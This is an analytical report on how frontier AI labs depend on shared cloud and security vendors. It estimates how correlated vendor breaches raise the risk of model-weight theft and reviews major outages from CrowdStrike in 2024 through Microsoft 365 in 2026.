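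A flaw common to four separate providers makes their combined risk somewhat more like that of one shared provider. Suppose that in one year out of ten, attackers know of a serious flaw in a program that every provider uses. Each provider's risk is 11 percent in that year and 1 percent in the others, so the average is still 2 percent. The chance that two given providers are both breached in the same year is now 0.13 percent instead of 0.04 percent. The chance that all four are breached rises to about 0.0015 percent, roughly 90 times the earlier figure, while the chance of at least one theft drops slightly, to 7.3 percent.

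A flaw that opened every provider at once would have a greater effect. If it accounted for a quarter of each provider's 2 percent annual risk of a breach, the chance of all four labs losing their weights would be 0.5 percent a year, about 30,000 times the chance if breaches were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. The servers are in different places, so a fire at one leaves the others running, and an attacker who had to guess a different password for each would need 13 times the effort. But if they all ran the same program, an attacker who found a back door in it could break into all 13 with hardly more effort than one, however far apart they were.

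### How insurers model a failed cloud

Insurers have studied this problem across thousands of businesses rather than four labs. An insurer can pay its customers' claims because it expects only a few of them to have a bad year at the same time. Insurers use the term accumulation for cases where one event produces many claims. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) traces accumulation to common computer systems and complex connections between companies. It distinguishes idiosyncratic risks, which strike each company independently, from systematic risks, which strike many through a common factor, and systemic risks, which spread from company to company. Theft from a shared vendor is closest to a systematic risk, because it can affect several labs even if they have no connection with one another.

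*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) proposes a way for insurers to stress-test themselves against a cloud outage, which the European insurance regulator had already named as one of the main scenarios for these tests. In the paper's model, a company's loss from an outage depends on its turnover, the share of its cloud work that uses the failed provider, and how the interruption unfolds. In an ordinary year, interruptions strike companies separately, with a probability that depends on the provider. In the stress scenario, every customer of one provider goes down at once and for the same length of time.

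The cost of an interruption depends on its length and on whether the customer has a backup plan. A company without a plan that loses €2,700 a day, the average that Lopez and Nkameni assign to one of their providers, would lose €8,100 over a two-day outage and two more days of gradual recovery. A plan that starts after one day and prevents 60 percent of the loss from then on would reduce the total to €4,860.

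Lopez and Nkameni tried the method on an invented portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized companies and five cloud providers. The yearly chance that a provider's customer suffers an interruption ranged from 22 to 81 percent, much higher than the 2 percent for theft because most interruptions are minor. They also assumed that interruptions at different providers are related, possibly because of common software, login systems and network connections. For example, two of the providers had chances of 36 and 22 percent. If their interruptions were independent, both would affect the same customer in 8 percent of years, but Lopez and Nkameni used 16 percent. They describe these numbers as plausible assumptions rather than estimates, because public data on cloud failures are scarce.

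The insurer in the model looks for the mix of customers that earns a set profit while keeping both ordinary year-to-year variation and losses in the stress scenario low. The best mix was uneven, and in most cases the largest share went to users of the least reliable provider, because premiums rise with expected losses and those customers were the most profitable. An insurer that looked only at ordinary years could therefore make good money while building up a dangerous concentration, which the stress test is meant to limit.

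Lopez and Nkameni do not give the stress scenario a probability, since they think nobody can accurately estimate the probability of an event that has not yet happened. Instead, the insurer works out what the failure would cost and decides how much weight to give it, for instance by comparing the cost with the capital it has set aside. This avoids the weakest part of the four-lab model, the 2 percent probability. A regulator could do the same by asking how many labs' weights a single vendor holds. An insurer that finds the potential cost too high can change its mix of customers, but no one currently chooses the mix of vendors for the labs as a group.

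Most of their loss model doesn't apply to theft, because in the model a company's losses shrink once its backup plan starts and end some time after the provider restores service.

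## Which labs depend on which vendors

Those calculations were for labs that share either all of their providers or none. OpenAI and Anthropic share some but not all of theirs. Both sell their models through Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic also sells through Google.

A cloud company that sells a lab's model may run the model on its own machines, which then need a readable copy of the weights. Or it may only handle login and billing, and pass each request to machines that the lab runs elsewhere. In that case, an intruder at the cloud company would find customers' accounts but not the weights.

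Training models in a vendor's cloud exposes versions that the lab has not yet released, while using the cloud only to serve customers exposes finished models.

### OpenAI at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud supplier under new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need, but OpenAI may now serve them through any cloud provider. Microsoft also keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. A licence to a model is of little use without the weights, so Microsoft presumably has copies for its own products. If so, a thief could still try to steal the weights from Microsoft even if OpenAI moved all its computing elsewhere.

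Amazon is the other big supplier. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, and to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the chips would serve AI agents and "other advanced workloads", which may or may not include training. Amazon's developers will also be able to adapt OpenAI's models for Amazon's own products, which may create still more copies of the models.

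Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of the deal, $15 billion of it at the start and the rest when certain conditions are met. Microsoft is also a major shareholder. These investments weaken one worry from the economic model of competing platforms, in which a platform lost only its fee when intruders robbed it. A theft that reduced OpenAI's value would cost both vendors money as investors, so they have more reason to prevent it than a vendor with no stake in the company.

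Amazon sells OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its cloud service for using models from several developers. According to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to use these models in production since 1 June, and GPT-5.5 runs on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its answers. Amazon's software must therefore have access to the weights in a usable form.

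According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, Bedrock keeps models in deployment accounts, with one account per model developer in every region (a geographic group of data centres) where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training it into the accounts, which the developer cannot access.

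This general description mentions neither OpenAI nor weights. But the software could not answer prompts without the weights, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also states that AWS deploys the models within AWS. The weights of GPT-5.5 are therefore almost certainly in Amazon's data centres. They are probably in several, since OpenAI offers its models in both Amazon's commercial regions and the regions Amazon reserves for the US government.

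An intruder who took over one deployment account would get one developer's models, but one who controlled the Bedrock team's administrative tools might get every developer's models in every region. AWS does not describe what separates the accounts at the administrative level.

Model developers cannot enter the accounts, so they cannot read what Bedrock's customers type or check the logs for signs that someone is copying their model. OpenAI therefore depends on Amazon to detect copying through Bedrock.

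When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said customers would get the model through Azure and Bedrock, among other places. It also plans to bring Daybreak, its programme of AI models and tools for cyber defence, to Amazon's cloud. The weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws would be a particularly attractive target for people who break into cloud companies.

For some products, the cloud used depends on which company the customer buys from. Frontier is OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, companies that buy it from Amazon use Bedrock, while those that buy it from OpenAI use Azure. Both clouds therefore need access to the models behind it.

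OpenAI may also use a third hyperscaler. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, noted that OpenAI already had a deal with Google Cloud before the April terms. This is weaker evidence than the Bedrock documentation because a contract for computing power does not show what the lab runs on it.

### Claude on three clouds

Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner in 2024 and agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, so unreleased versions of Claude have probably been on both companies' clouds. Anthropic sells Claude in two forms on each of the three big clouds. In the table, "operates" means running the service that answers customers' requests.

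| Service in late 2026 | Who operates it | Where the model runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's cloud |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's cloud |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's cloud, possibly elsewhere for older customer workspaces |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's cloud |
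| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google's cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | "Anthropic infrastructure", location not given |

The two Amazon services look alike to a buyer, who pays Amazon for either. Amazon runs the models in Bedrock. According to Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the other service itself on machines it rents from Amazon, while Amazon handles logins, permissions and billing. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic might still run the model outside Amazon's cloud.

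Google's arrangement is similar. Google operates one service and is responsible for customers' data, while Anthropic operates the other, which also runs on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Google Cloud serves Claude through endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) that cover a single region, a group of regions or the whole world. This choice helps customers whose data must stay in one country, and it probably requires copies of the weights in many places.

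Microsoft, through its Foundry service, is the clearest case of a vendor that sells some models it does not hold. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between a version that runs on Azure and one that runs on "Anthropic infrastructure". The guide lists 18 Claude models, but only seven are available on Azure, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Fable models and the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers, run solely on Anthropic infrastructure. The reason could be security, a shortage of suitable chips or the order in which engineers did the work.

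Anthropic's guide does not identify the data centres behind this infrastructure. Anthropic rents a great deal of computing from Amazon and Google, so some of the data centres may well belong to them. A customer who buys Claude from Microsoft and keeps a second contract with Amazon as a backup could therefore be relying on the same Amazon data centres under both contracts.

It is hard to know how much protection a lab gains by operating the service itself. Anthropic can monitor its own systems on Azure but not Bedrock's accounts, and an intruder would have to get from Microsoft's control plane into Anthropic's tenant. But Microsoft still runs the underlying machines. Amazon needs working access to the weights in Bedrock, so its staff and tools are already close to them. An intruder deep inside either provider might be able to steal the weights, but one with only some stolen employee logins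 would probably find the models in Bedrock easier to reach.

### What the labs disclose

The labs publish a fair amount about their vendors, mostly for buyers and investors. Deal announcements give figures in gigawatts and dollars. Customer guides describe precisely how conversations are handled, because many customers have legal duties concerning their data. Anthropic, for example, explains that conversations its safety systems flag in the Azure version stay on Azure, while the systems' scores go to Anthropic's computers elsewhere. An intruder in Azure could therefore find some of the most sensitive conversations, even without reaching the model.

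An outsider can infer from these guides where a model's weights must be for it to answer requests, but not how many copies exist, who holds the decryption keys or where a lab stores its backups. The arrangements can also change quickly. Anthropic warns customers of its Amazon platform that the underlying services "might change without notice".

In a discussion that Habryka started on the forum LessWrong, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, wrote that the lab applied ASL-3, the security standard it then used for its more dangerous models, to all of its cloud deployments. He added that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka was sceptical but accepted that publishing the details could help attackers. By Clinton's account, Anthropic held its own machines and its partners' to the same standard, but outsiders can't check how well a particular partner met it.

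The Atlantic Council found that cloud providers do not fully disclose flaws that require no action from customers. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to give public identification numbers to critical flaws, but each company decides which of its flaws are critical. Labs therefore have only a partial record of how often their providers have come close to a serious breach.

### What the overlap does to the odds

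Suppose Anthropic keeps complete copies of its models with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI keeps copies with Amazon and Microsoft. Keep the invented 2 percent yearly risk for each provider, and assume again that breaches are independent and expose every lab's weights there. Both labs are exposed if someone breaks into Amazon or Microsoft. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 3.96 percent a year.

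If the two labs instead spread their five copies over five different companies, the chance of both being exposed in the same year would be 0.23 percent. The overlap makes joint exposure about 17 times as likely without changing either lab's own risk, which stays at 5.88 percent for Anthropic and 3.96 percent for OpenAI. In this example, OpenAI can never be exposed alone, because Anthropic also uses both of OpenAI's providers.

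The chance of joint exposure depends on the hosting details in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 does not run on Azure, so Amazon is the only provider that clearly hosts both it and OpenAI's models. Both would be exposed if someone broke into Amazon, or into both Microsoft and Google in the same year, and the annual chance of this is 2.04 percent. If OpenAI also kept its weights at Google, the chance would go back up to 3.96 percent for Fable and would be 5.88 percent for Claude models hosted on all three clouds.

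These numbers illustrate the effect of overlap and are not forecasts. The most doubtful assumption is that a breach exposes everything, particularly for Amazon, where the deployment accounts at least separate models by developer and region. A breach confined to one of those accounts would expose only one lab, so the overlap would make no difference.

### Logins that several labs accept

OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID to check staff logins in 2024, when it described its research clusters, and may still do so. Companies that use Claude through Foundry can also log in with Entra ID, according to Microsoft's announcement of the service. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both rely on Entra ID, OpenAI for staff logins and Anthropic for some customers' logins.

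An intruder who could forge Entra ID tokens might use an OpenAI engineer's login as a step toward the model's weights. At Anthropic, the same intruder might reach only a Claude customer's account, which would let them send requests to the model at the customer's expense. Counting the vendors that labs share would therefore overstate the danger here.

Forged customer logins could still give an intruder access to models that a lab keeps from the general public. Most Claude models in Foundry accept either an Entra ID token or an API key, a fixed string that works like a password. Anthropic tells customers to use Entra ID tokens for the Mythos models. These tokens typically expire after an hour, so a stolen token is less useful than a stolen key. But an intruder who could create new tokens might pose as a customer Anthropic had approved and use Mythos without needing its weights.

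In Amazon's version, a customer who wants to open Anthropic's management site first logs in to Amazon, which issues a signed token and sends the customer's browser on to Anthropic. To send a request to the model, a customer's program signs it with its Amazon credentials, and Amazon's gateway creates a token and forwards it to Anthropic. Customers also manage who belongs to their organisation through Amazon's permission system.

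Anthropic relies on Amazon to identify callers. An intruder who could make Amazon issue false tokens might impersonate any organisation on the platform, depending on what else Anthropic checks. The damage would probably be limited to those organisations, because customers who buy directly from Anthropic have separate organisations and log in without Amazon. This process doesn't give customers, or anyone impersonating them, access to the model weights.

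Labs also depend on companies that store their source code. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish open-source software on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but their public code does not show where they keep their private code. Private code is more valuable to an intruder because it may describe the model's architecture, and careless programmers sometimes leave passwords in it.

### Shared parts beneath separate contracts

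A list of contracts can miss vendors that other vendors depend on. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford 2012) warns of this with an imaginary company that stores its data with two cloud providers so that it can survive the failure of either. Each provider has several sites with separate network connections, but both buy those connections from the same network company, and neither tells its customer. When the network company fails, the customer loses both copies of its data at once.

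Ford, a computer scientist then at Yale, called the paper speculative. It was about outages, not theft. He expected cloud companies to resell and repackage one another's services in increasingly complicated ways, as banks had done with loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

Microsoft appears to resell computing capacity that it rents from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 share prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. OpenAI signed a large contract with CoreWeave in 2025. A lab that rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave may think it has two suppliers when some of the work it places with Microsoft runs in CoreWeave's data centres. The Atlantic Council warns that newer AI clouds may have less mature security than the hyperscalers, and that a shortage of chips may tempt customers to overlook this.

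Different clouds can also share a less visible dependence on the same software. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs on one machine use its Nvidia chips. The flaw affected customers of any cloud that used the toolkit. The Claude models on Azure run on Nvidia chips, according to Microsoft, and most other AI clouds offer Nvidia chips as well. OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium capacity at Amazon should be safe from flaws in Nvidia's software, although the Trainium software will have flaws of its own. A second chip supplier therefore provides some of the diversity that critics of monoculture wanted.

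Ford proposed that cloud companies reveal what their services depend on, so that someone could graph all the dependencies. In his graph, an AND point marks a service that needs all of the parts beneath it, and an OR point marks one that needs only one of them. A customer with copies at two providers gets an OR point, because either copy is enough to keep working. If both branches lead to the same network company, the graph shows that the second copy adds less safety than it seemed to.

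When a lab keeps copies of its weights with several vendors, one available copy is enough to survive an outage, but every copy must be secure to prevent theft. A shared network company matters much less for theft than for outages, because the weights it carries should be encrypted. For theft, the dangerous shared parts are those that handle unencrypted weights or control who can read them, such as the software that runs the chips, the identity provider and the key management system. An outage analysis might reasonably leave out some of these and focus on electricity and cables.

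Ford expected companies to refuse to publish such a graph and suggested they show it to a trusted third party instead, like the laboratories that certify electrical goods. No comparable third party exists for flaws that several clouds share. According to the Atlantic Council, when a researcher finds a weakness in one provider's platform, nobody systematically checks whether its competitors have it too.

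### Labs with their own data centres

Some developers depend much less on outside clouds. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs the data centres where it trains and serves its Gemini models. Meta has its own data centres, and xAI built one in Memphis in 2024. An intrusion at Amazon or Microsoft would not necessarily expose what these labs store in their own data centres.

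Labs tend to lose some of this separation when they serve customers. Microsoft began selling xAI's Grok models through Azure in 2025, although xAI had trained them on its own machines. Meta signed a large contract with CoreWeave the same year, joining OpenAI as a CoreWeave customer. The French developer Mistral sells its commercial models through all three hyperscalers. Mistral and Meta have also published the weights of many models for anyone to download, so theft of those weights is not a concern.

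Google is the hardest case to classify. It doesn't need a rival's cloud for Gemini, but it rents its own cloud to Anthropic, and perhaps to OpenAI for some purposes. If an intruder took control of systems that Google uses for both its customers and its own AI work, Gemini and Claude could be stolen together. The likelihood depends on how strictly Google separates customer systems from its own, and on whether its engineers use the same login system for both. For an outside lab, Google has one advantage over an ordinary cloud vendor, because it could lose its own models in such a break-in, but it also competes with the lab whose weights it stores.

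## What outages show about shared vendors

Contracts and customer guides reveal only some of the vendors the labs share. Outages can reveal more, because when a vendor's service stops, everyone who depends on it has trouble at about the same time, including customers who did not know they depended on it. Outages happen several times a year and serve as rough natural experiments, since no lab would let a researcher switch off its vendors one at a time to see what breaks.

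Outages that happen close together are weak evidence of a shared vendor. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had trouble within a few hours. One plausible explanation is that ChatGPT failed first and its users overwhelmed the other two. Companies with no vendor in common could fail together this way, so it matters whether anyone has traced the cause.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

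Engineers have traced the cause of the CrowdStrike failure in detail. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to detect signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect programs starting and files changing. A fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but a fault in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

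CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensor. The company released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, which told the existing code what to look for. To keep pace with new attacks, CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had no comparable way to delay them.

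The failure began with a sensor version that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. It could detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for the new rules listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testing missed this because the 21st position always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. Four sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April also had the wildcard, and they worked normally.

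At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then it had reached Windows computers that were online and running the February version of CrowdStrike's software or a later one. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

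Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early in Windows startup, so a computer could crash again before downloading the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired network because it connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, someone had to start it in Safe Mode, a reduced version of Windows for repairs, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

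Rented virtual machines were easier to repair in one respect, because an administrator could attach the broken machine's disk to a healthy one or restore a copy made before 04:09. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the CrowdStrike failure affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total. The damage was large because the affected companies ran airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). The figure is rough because Parametrix published it five days after the event. It found that the outage directly affected 125 of the companies, including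 all six airlines, which lost an average of $143 million each. Manufacturers were the largest group by revenue but lost only $36 million between them.

### The dispute over concentration

Within days, people were arguing about whether the market or the company was at fault. Lina Khan, then chair of the US competition and consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that such incidents "reveal how concentration can create fragile systems". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blamed decades of weak antitrust enforcement. Its *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and the Digital Monoculture* (2024) notes that a CrowdStrike update had already disrupted two versions of Linux that April. The effect on each device was similar, but few people noticed because few organisations ran that combination.

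Geer, the lead author of the 2003 monoculture report, also returned to the argument in *It Is Time to Act* (2024). He argued that risk comes from dependence, and that dependence passes from one supplier to the next, so a company can depend on something it has never bought. He concluded that security policy and competition policy could no longer be separate, because some failures will always spread if any technology is allowed to become universal.

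CrowdStrike had 15 percent of the security software market in 2023, according to Gartner figures in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* gives another research firm's estimate of 18.5 percent for a narrower part of the market. Both shares are far below the 50 percent limit that the 2003 report proposed for operating systems in critical industries.

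But a vendor with a modest share of a whole market can serve a large share of the customers that matter most. Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage* reported that CrowdStrike worked with 298 of the Fortune 500, almost 60 percent. If all 125 companies that Parametrix counted were CrowdStrike customers, one faulty file seriously affected about 42 percent of CrowdStrike's Fortune 500 customers. AI labs are a much smaller group than the Fortune 500, so a vendor could serve most of them with only a small share of the wider market.

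Others thought that CrowdStrike's release practice was the main problem. Roslyn Layton, writing for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, argued that concentration also protects customers day to day, since a large security company can take on state-sponsored hackers that most companies could not handle alone. She favoured releasing updates to a few machines at a time over breaking up large vendors. She cited Birman and Schneider's defence of uniform systems, but their main argument was about attackers who exploit bad settings. No attack caused the 19 July outage, so their argument supports her general view of large vendors better than her view of this outage.

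According to The New Republic, Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, called monoculture an "inevitable reality" because there are only a few operating systems. She also thought the same accident could happen with any security vendor's update, the magazine reported. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, accepted that Microsoft's ubiquity was a danger but noted that government agencies already had too few skilled staff to maintain several different systems. The Internet Governance Project (2024) reported other explanations, including poor design choices and the absence of legal liability for software makers.

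The two main explanations are compatible. A vendor's release practice affects how often a bad update gets out and how many customers receive it, while its market share limits how many could. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If four vendors had each protected a quarter of those machines and one had made the same mistake, about 2.1 million would have crashed. Four equally careless vendors would also make four times as many mistakes as one. For this failure, staged release would have helped far more than competition.

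CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

### Cloud and network failures in 2025

CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' machines, but the large failures of 2025 happened inside the vendors' own systems, where customers could do little but wait. Several of these failures interrupted AI services.

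On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed in every region. In its incident report, Google traced the failure to Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control that could not handle policies with blank fields. When such a policy arrived, a database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Engineers found a way to switch off the faulty code within about 40 minutes, but one large region took nearly three hours to recover, partly because so many restarting programs queried the same database at once.

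Google's failure also disabled part of Cloudflare, a company that filters out attacks on websites and speeds up their delivery. One of Cloudflare's storage services relied on Google Cloud, and Cloudflare products that used that storage, including a login service, failed for about two and a half hours. OpenAI reported trouble with single sign-on and some other login methods. Cloudflare's reliance on Google is close to the hidden dependence that Ford imagined in 2012, since a Cloudflare customer could have stopped working because of a fault at Google without ever having hired Google.

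On 20 October, a timing error between two automated programs emptied the address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Other Amazon services could no longer find the database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. Perplexity's chief executive said Amazon's problem had taken his service down. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Azure Front Door, the network that directs visitors to many Azure services, caused just over eight hours of disruption. Microsoft's safety checks should have blocked the change, but a defect in the checks let it through.

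The outage that most clearly showed rival labs' dependence on the same vendor was Cloudflare's on 18 November. Its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sent this file to its whole network every few minutes, and the program that read it crashed because the file exceeded a fixed length limit. ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users. As in the CrowdStrike outage, no one had thought of the routine data file as code or tested the limit, and the distribution system sent the file everywhere at once.

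Cloudflare promised to make its file handling safer, but it had another outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28 percent of the web traffic it handled. Its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and they made the change through a configuration system that updated the whole network within seconds. Security companies have good reason to deploy protections everywhere at once, but this makes their mistakes hard to contain.

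| Date | What failed | Duration | AI services affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud's request checks, then Cloudflare storage | Nearly 3 hours in the slowest region, longer for some products; about 2.5 hours at Cloudflare | Some OpenAI logins |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's database service in Northern Virginia | About 15 hours | Perplexity |
| 29 October 2025 | Azure Front Door | Just over 8 hours | Microsoft Copilot |
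| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's network | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | ChatGPT and Claude |
| 12–13 November 2026 | Microsoft 365's gateway servers | 23 hours 50 minutes | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude's connections to Microsoft 365 |

A vendor failure can also affect only one lab. A power failure at a Microsoft data centre interrupted ChatGPT on 26 December 2024. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but switching to them required manual help from its cloud provider. Labs also cause some outages themselves. Two weeks before the power failure, OpenAI had brought down ChatGPT for several hours by installing new monitoring software that overloaded its systems.

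A tracker run by the company Control Plane listed three major Azure incidents in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). Power or cooling trouble affected the West US region for more than 20 hours in February, a software or automation fault affected East US for almost 12 hours in April, and lightning disturbed the cooling in West US 2 for 22 hours in May. Each incident lasted longer than the nearly nine hours a year that a customer would expect to be offline at a rate of 0.1 percent. But each stayed in one region, so a customer with working copies in another region could have carried on. The faults that crossed regions in 2025 were in software or settings that the provider applied everywhere.

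The same tracker lists 62 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare from January 2020 to 10 November 2026. Eighteen of them were in 2026, compared with about seven a year over the previous six years. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase.

### Microsoft 365 in November 2026

The longest outage in the table came two days after that count ended. Microsoft 365, a suite of email and office services, was down worldwide from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). People in more than 70 countries reported problems. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated total losses at about $7 billion.

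Microsoft traced the outage to gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to the services behind them. In July it had made a code change that could freeze these servers under heavy traffic because parts of the program waited too long for one another. Microsoft (2026) stated in its incident report that the defect existed only in a configuration made for Exchange Online, its hosted email service, and not in ordinary Windows. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Microsoft staff had encountered the bug before.

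According to Microsoft's incident report, reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams (the company's meeting and chat service) and the daily peak in North American use together exposed the defect on 12 November. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said an unrelated problem had already taken nearly 14 percent of the gateway capacity out of service, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). He also said that about 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic had moved from a second gateway system to the one that also served email.

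A safeguard in Microsoft's traffic system made the failure worse by sending users of unresponsive gateway servers to the servers that still worked. With 14 percent of servers missing, each of the others has to carry about 16 percent more traffic than usual. Once 80 percent have frozen, the rest would have to carry five times their usual traffic if all users kept trying to connect, so they freeze too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive. Undoing the July change was not enough, and engineers had to disconnect the servers in batches, install a repair and restart them.

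This history weakens the case that staged release is enough. Microsoft had rolled out the July change gradually over several weeks, as CrowdStrike's critics wanted, and saw no trouble for more than three months. Its load tests used older servers with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe. Staged release catches a file that crashes every machine within minutes, but it may miss a defect that appears only on the newest machines on an unusually busy day.

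The outage also shows that timing alone is weak evidence of a shared cause. Claude had two outages on 13 November while Microsoft 365 was still down. Users had trouble logging in to Claude from 09:58 to 11:58 UTC, and several Claude services slowed or failed from 13:09 to 15:38, according to Anthropic's status page as reported in Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. Anthropic blamed Microsoft only for the failure of features that connect Claude to customers' Microsoft email, calendars and files. Its engineers repaired the login problem hours before Microsoft 365 recovered, which should not have been possible if Claude's logins had depended entirely on the broken gateways.

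*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations the Microsoft outage affected. Losing office email for a day is a real problem for a lab, but it is weak evidence of how closely Microsoft is connected to the lab's models.

An incident at Amazon three days later, on 15 November, got less publicity but was more relevant to the question of access. Connection problems in Northern Virginia also affected sign-in requests to IAM Identity Center, which companies use to give their staff access to Amazon accounts, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026). Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had trouble too. Nobody gained access to anything through the outage, but a system whose failure stops people logging in is one that an intruder would like to control.

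### From a shared fault to a shared theft

These failures are strong evidence that one fault at a vendor can reach many customers quickly. CrowdStrike's file reached millions of machines in 78 minutes, and Google's bad policy spread around the world in seconds. An intruder who could send instructions through the same channels might have a similar reach, but the channels give less control than the damage suggests. CrowdStrike's rules were data that its sensor read, not programs, and the flaw let the sensor read memory it shouldn't have but not write there at will. A flaw that only crashes a machine is far less useful to thieves than one that lets them run their own commands.

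The outages also don't show that the isolation between tenants is weak, because a service can fail for every customer without exposing any customer's data. During the Microsoft 365 outage, customers lost access to their own mailboxes, and Microsoft found no sign of malicious activity. When Google's request checks crashed, requests usually returned an error message rather than anyone's data.

Repairs to prevent the next outage can make secrets less secure. After the June 2025 failure, Google promised to rebuild Service Control to "fail open", meaning that requests can go ahead when a check breaks down. That is sensible for a check on how much a customer has used, but a check on who may read a file should fail closed, blocking requests even when that is inconvenient. Some Cloudflare customers faced a similar choice in November 2025 and routed visitors around Cloudflare to get their websites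 back, which also removed its filter against attacks. A lab under pressure to restore a service used by hundreds of millions of people might be tempted to do the same.

The outages are least informative about the security of model weights. Cloudflare's failure stopped people from reaching ChatGPT and Claude, so both labs evidently placed it between their users and their models. An intruder at Cloudflare might be able to read some of that traffic or steal the tokens that keep users logged in, depending on how each lab had set up the service. The weights do not need to pass through Cloudflare. Even a failure in the cloud where a model runs would show only that the model needs that cloud to answer requests, not who could copy the weights.

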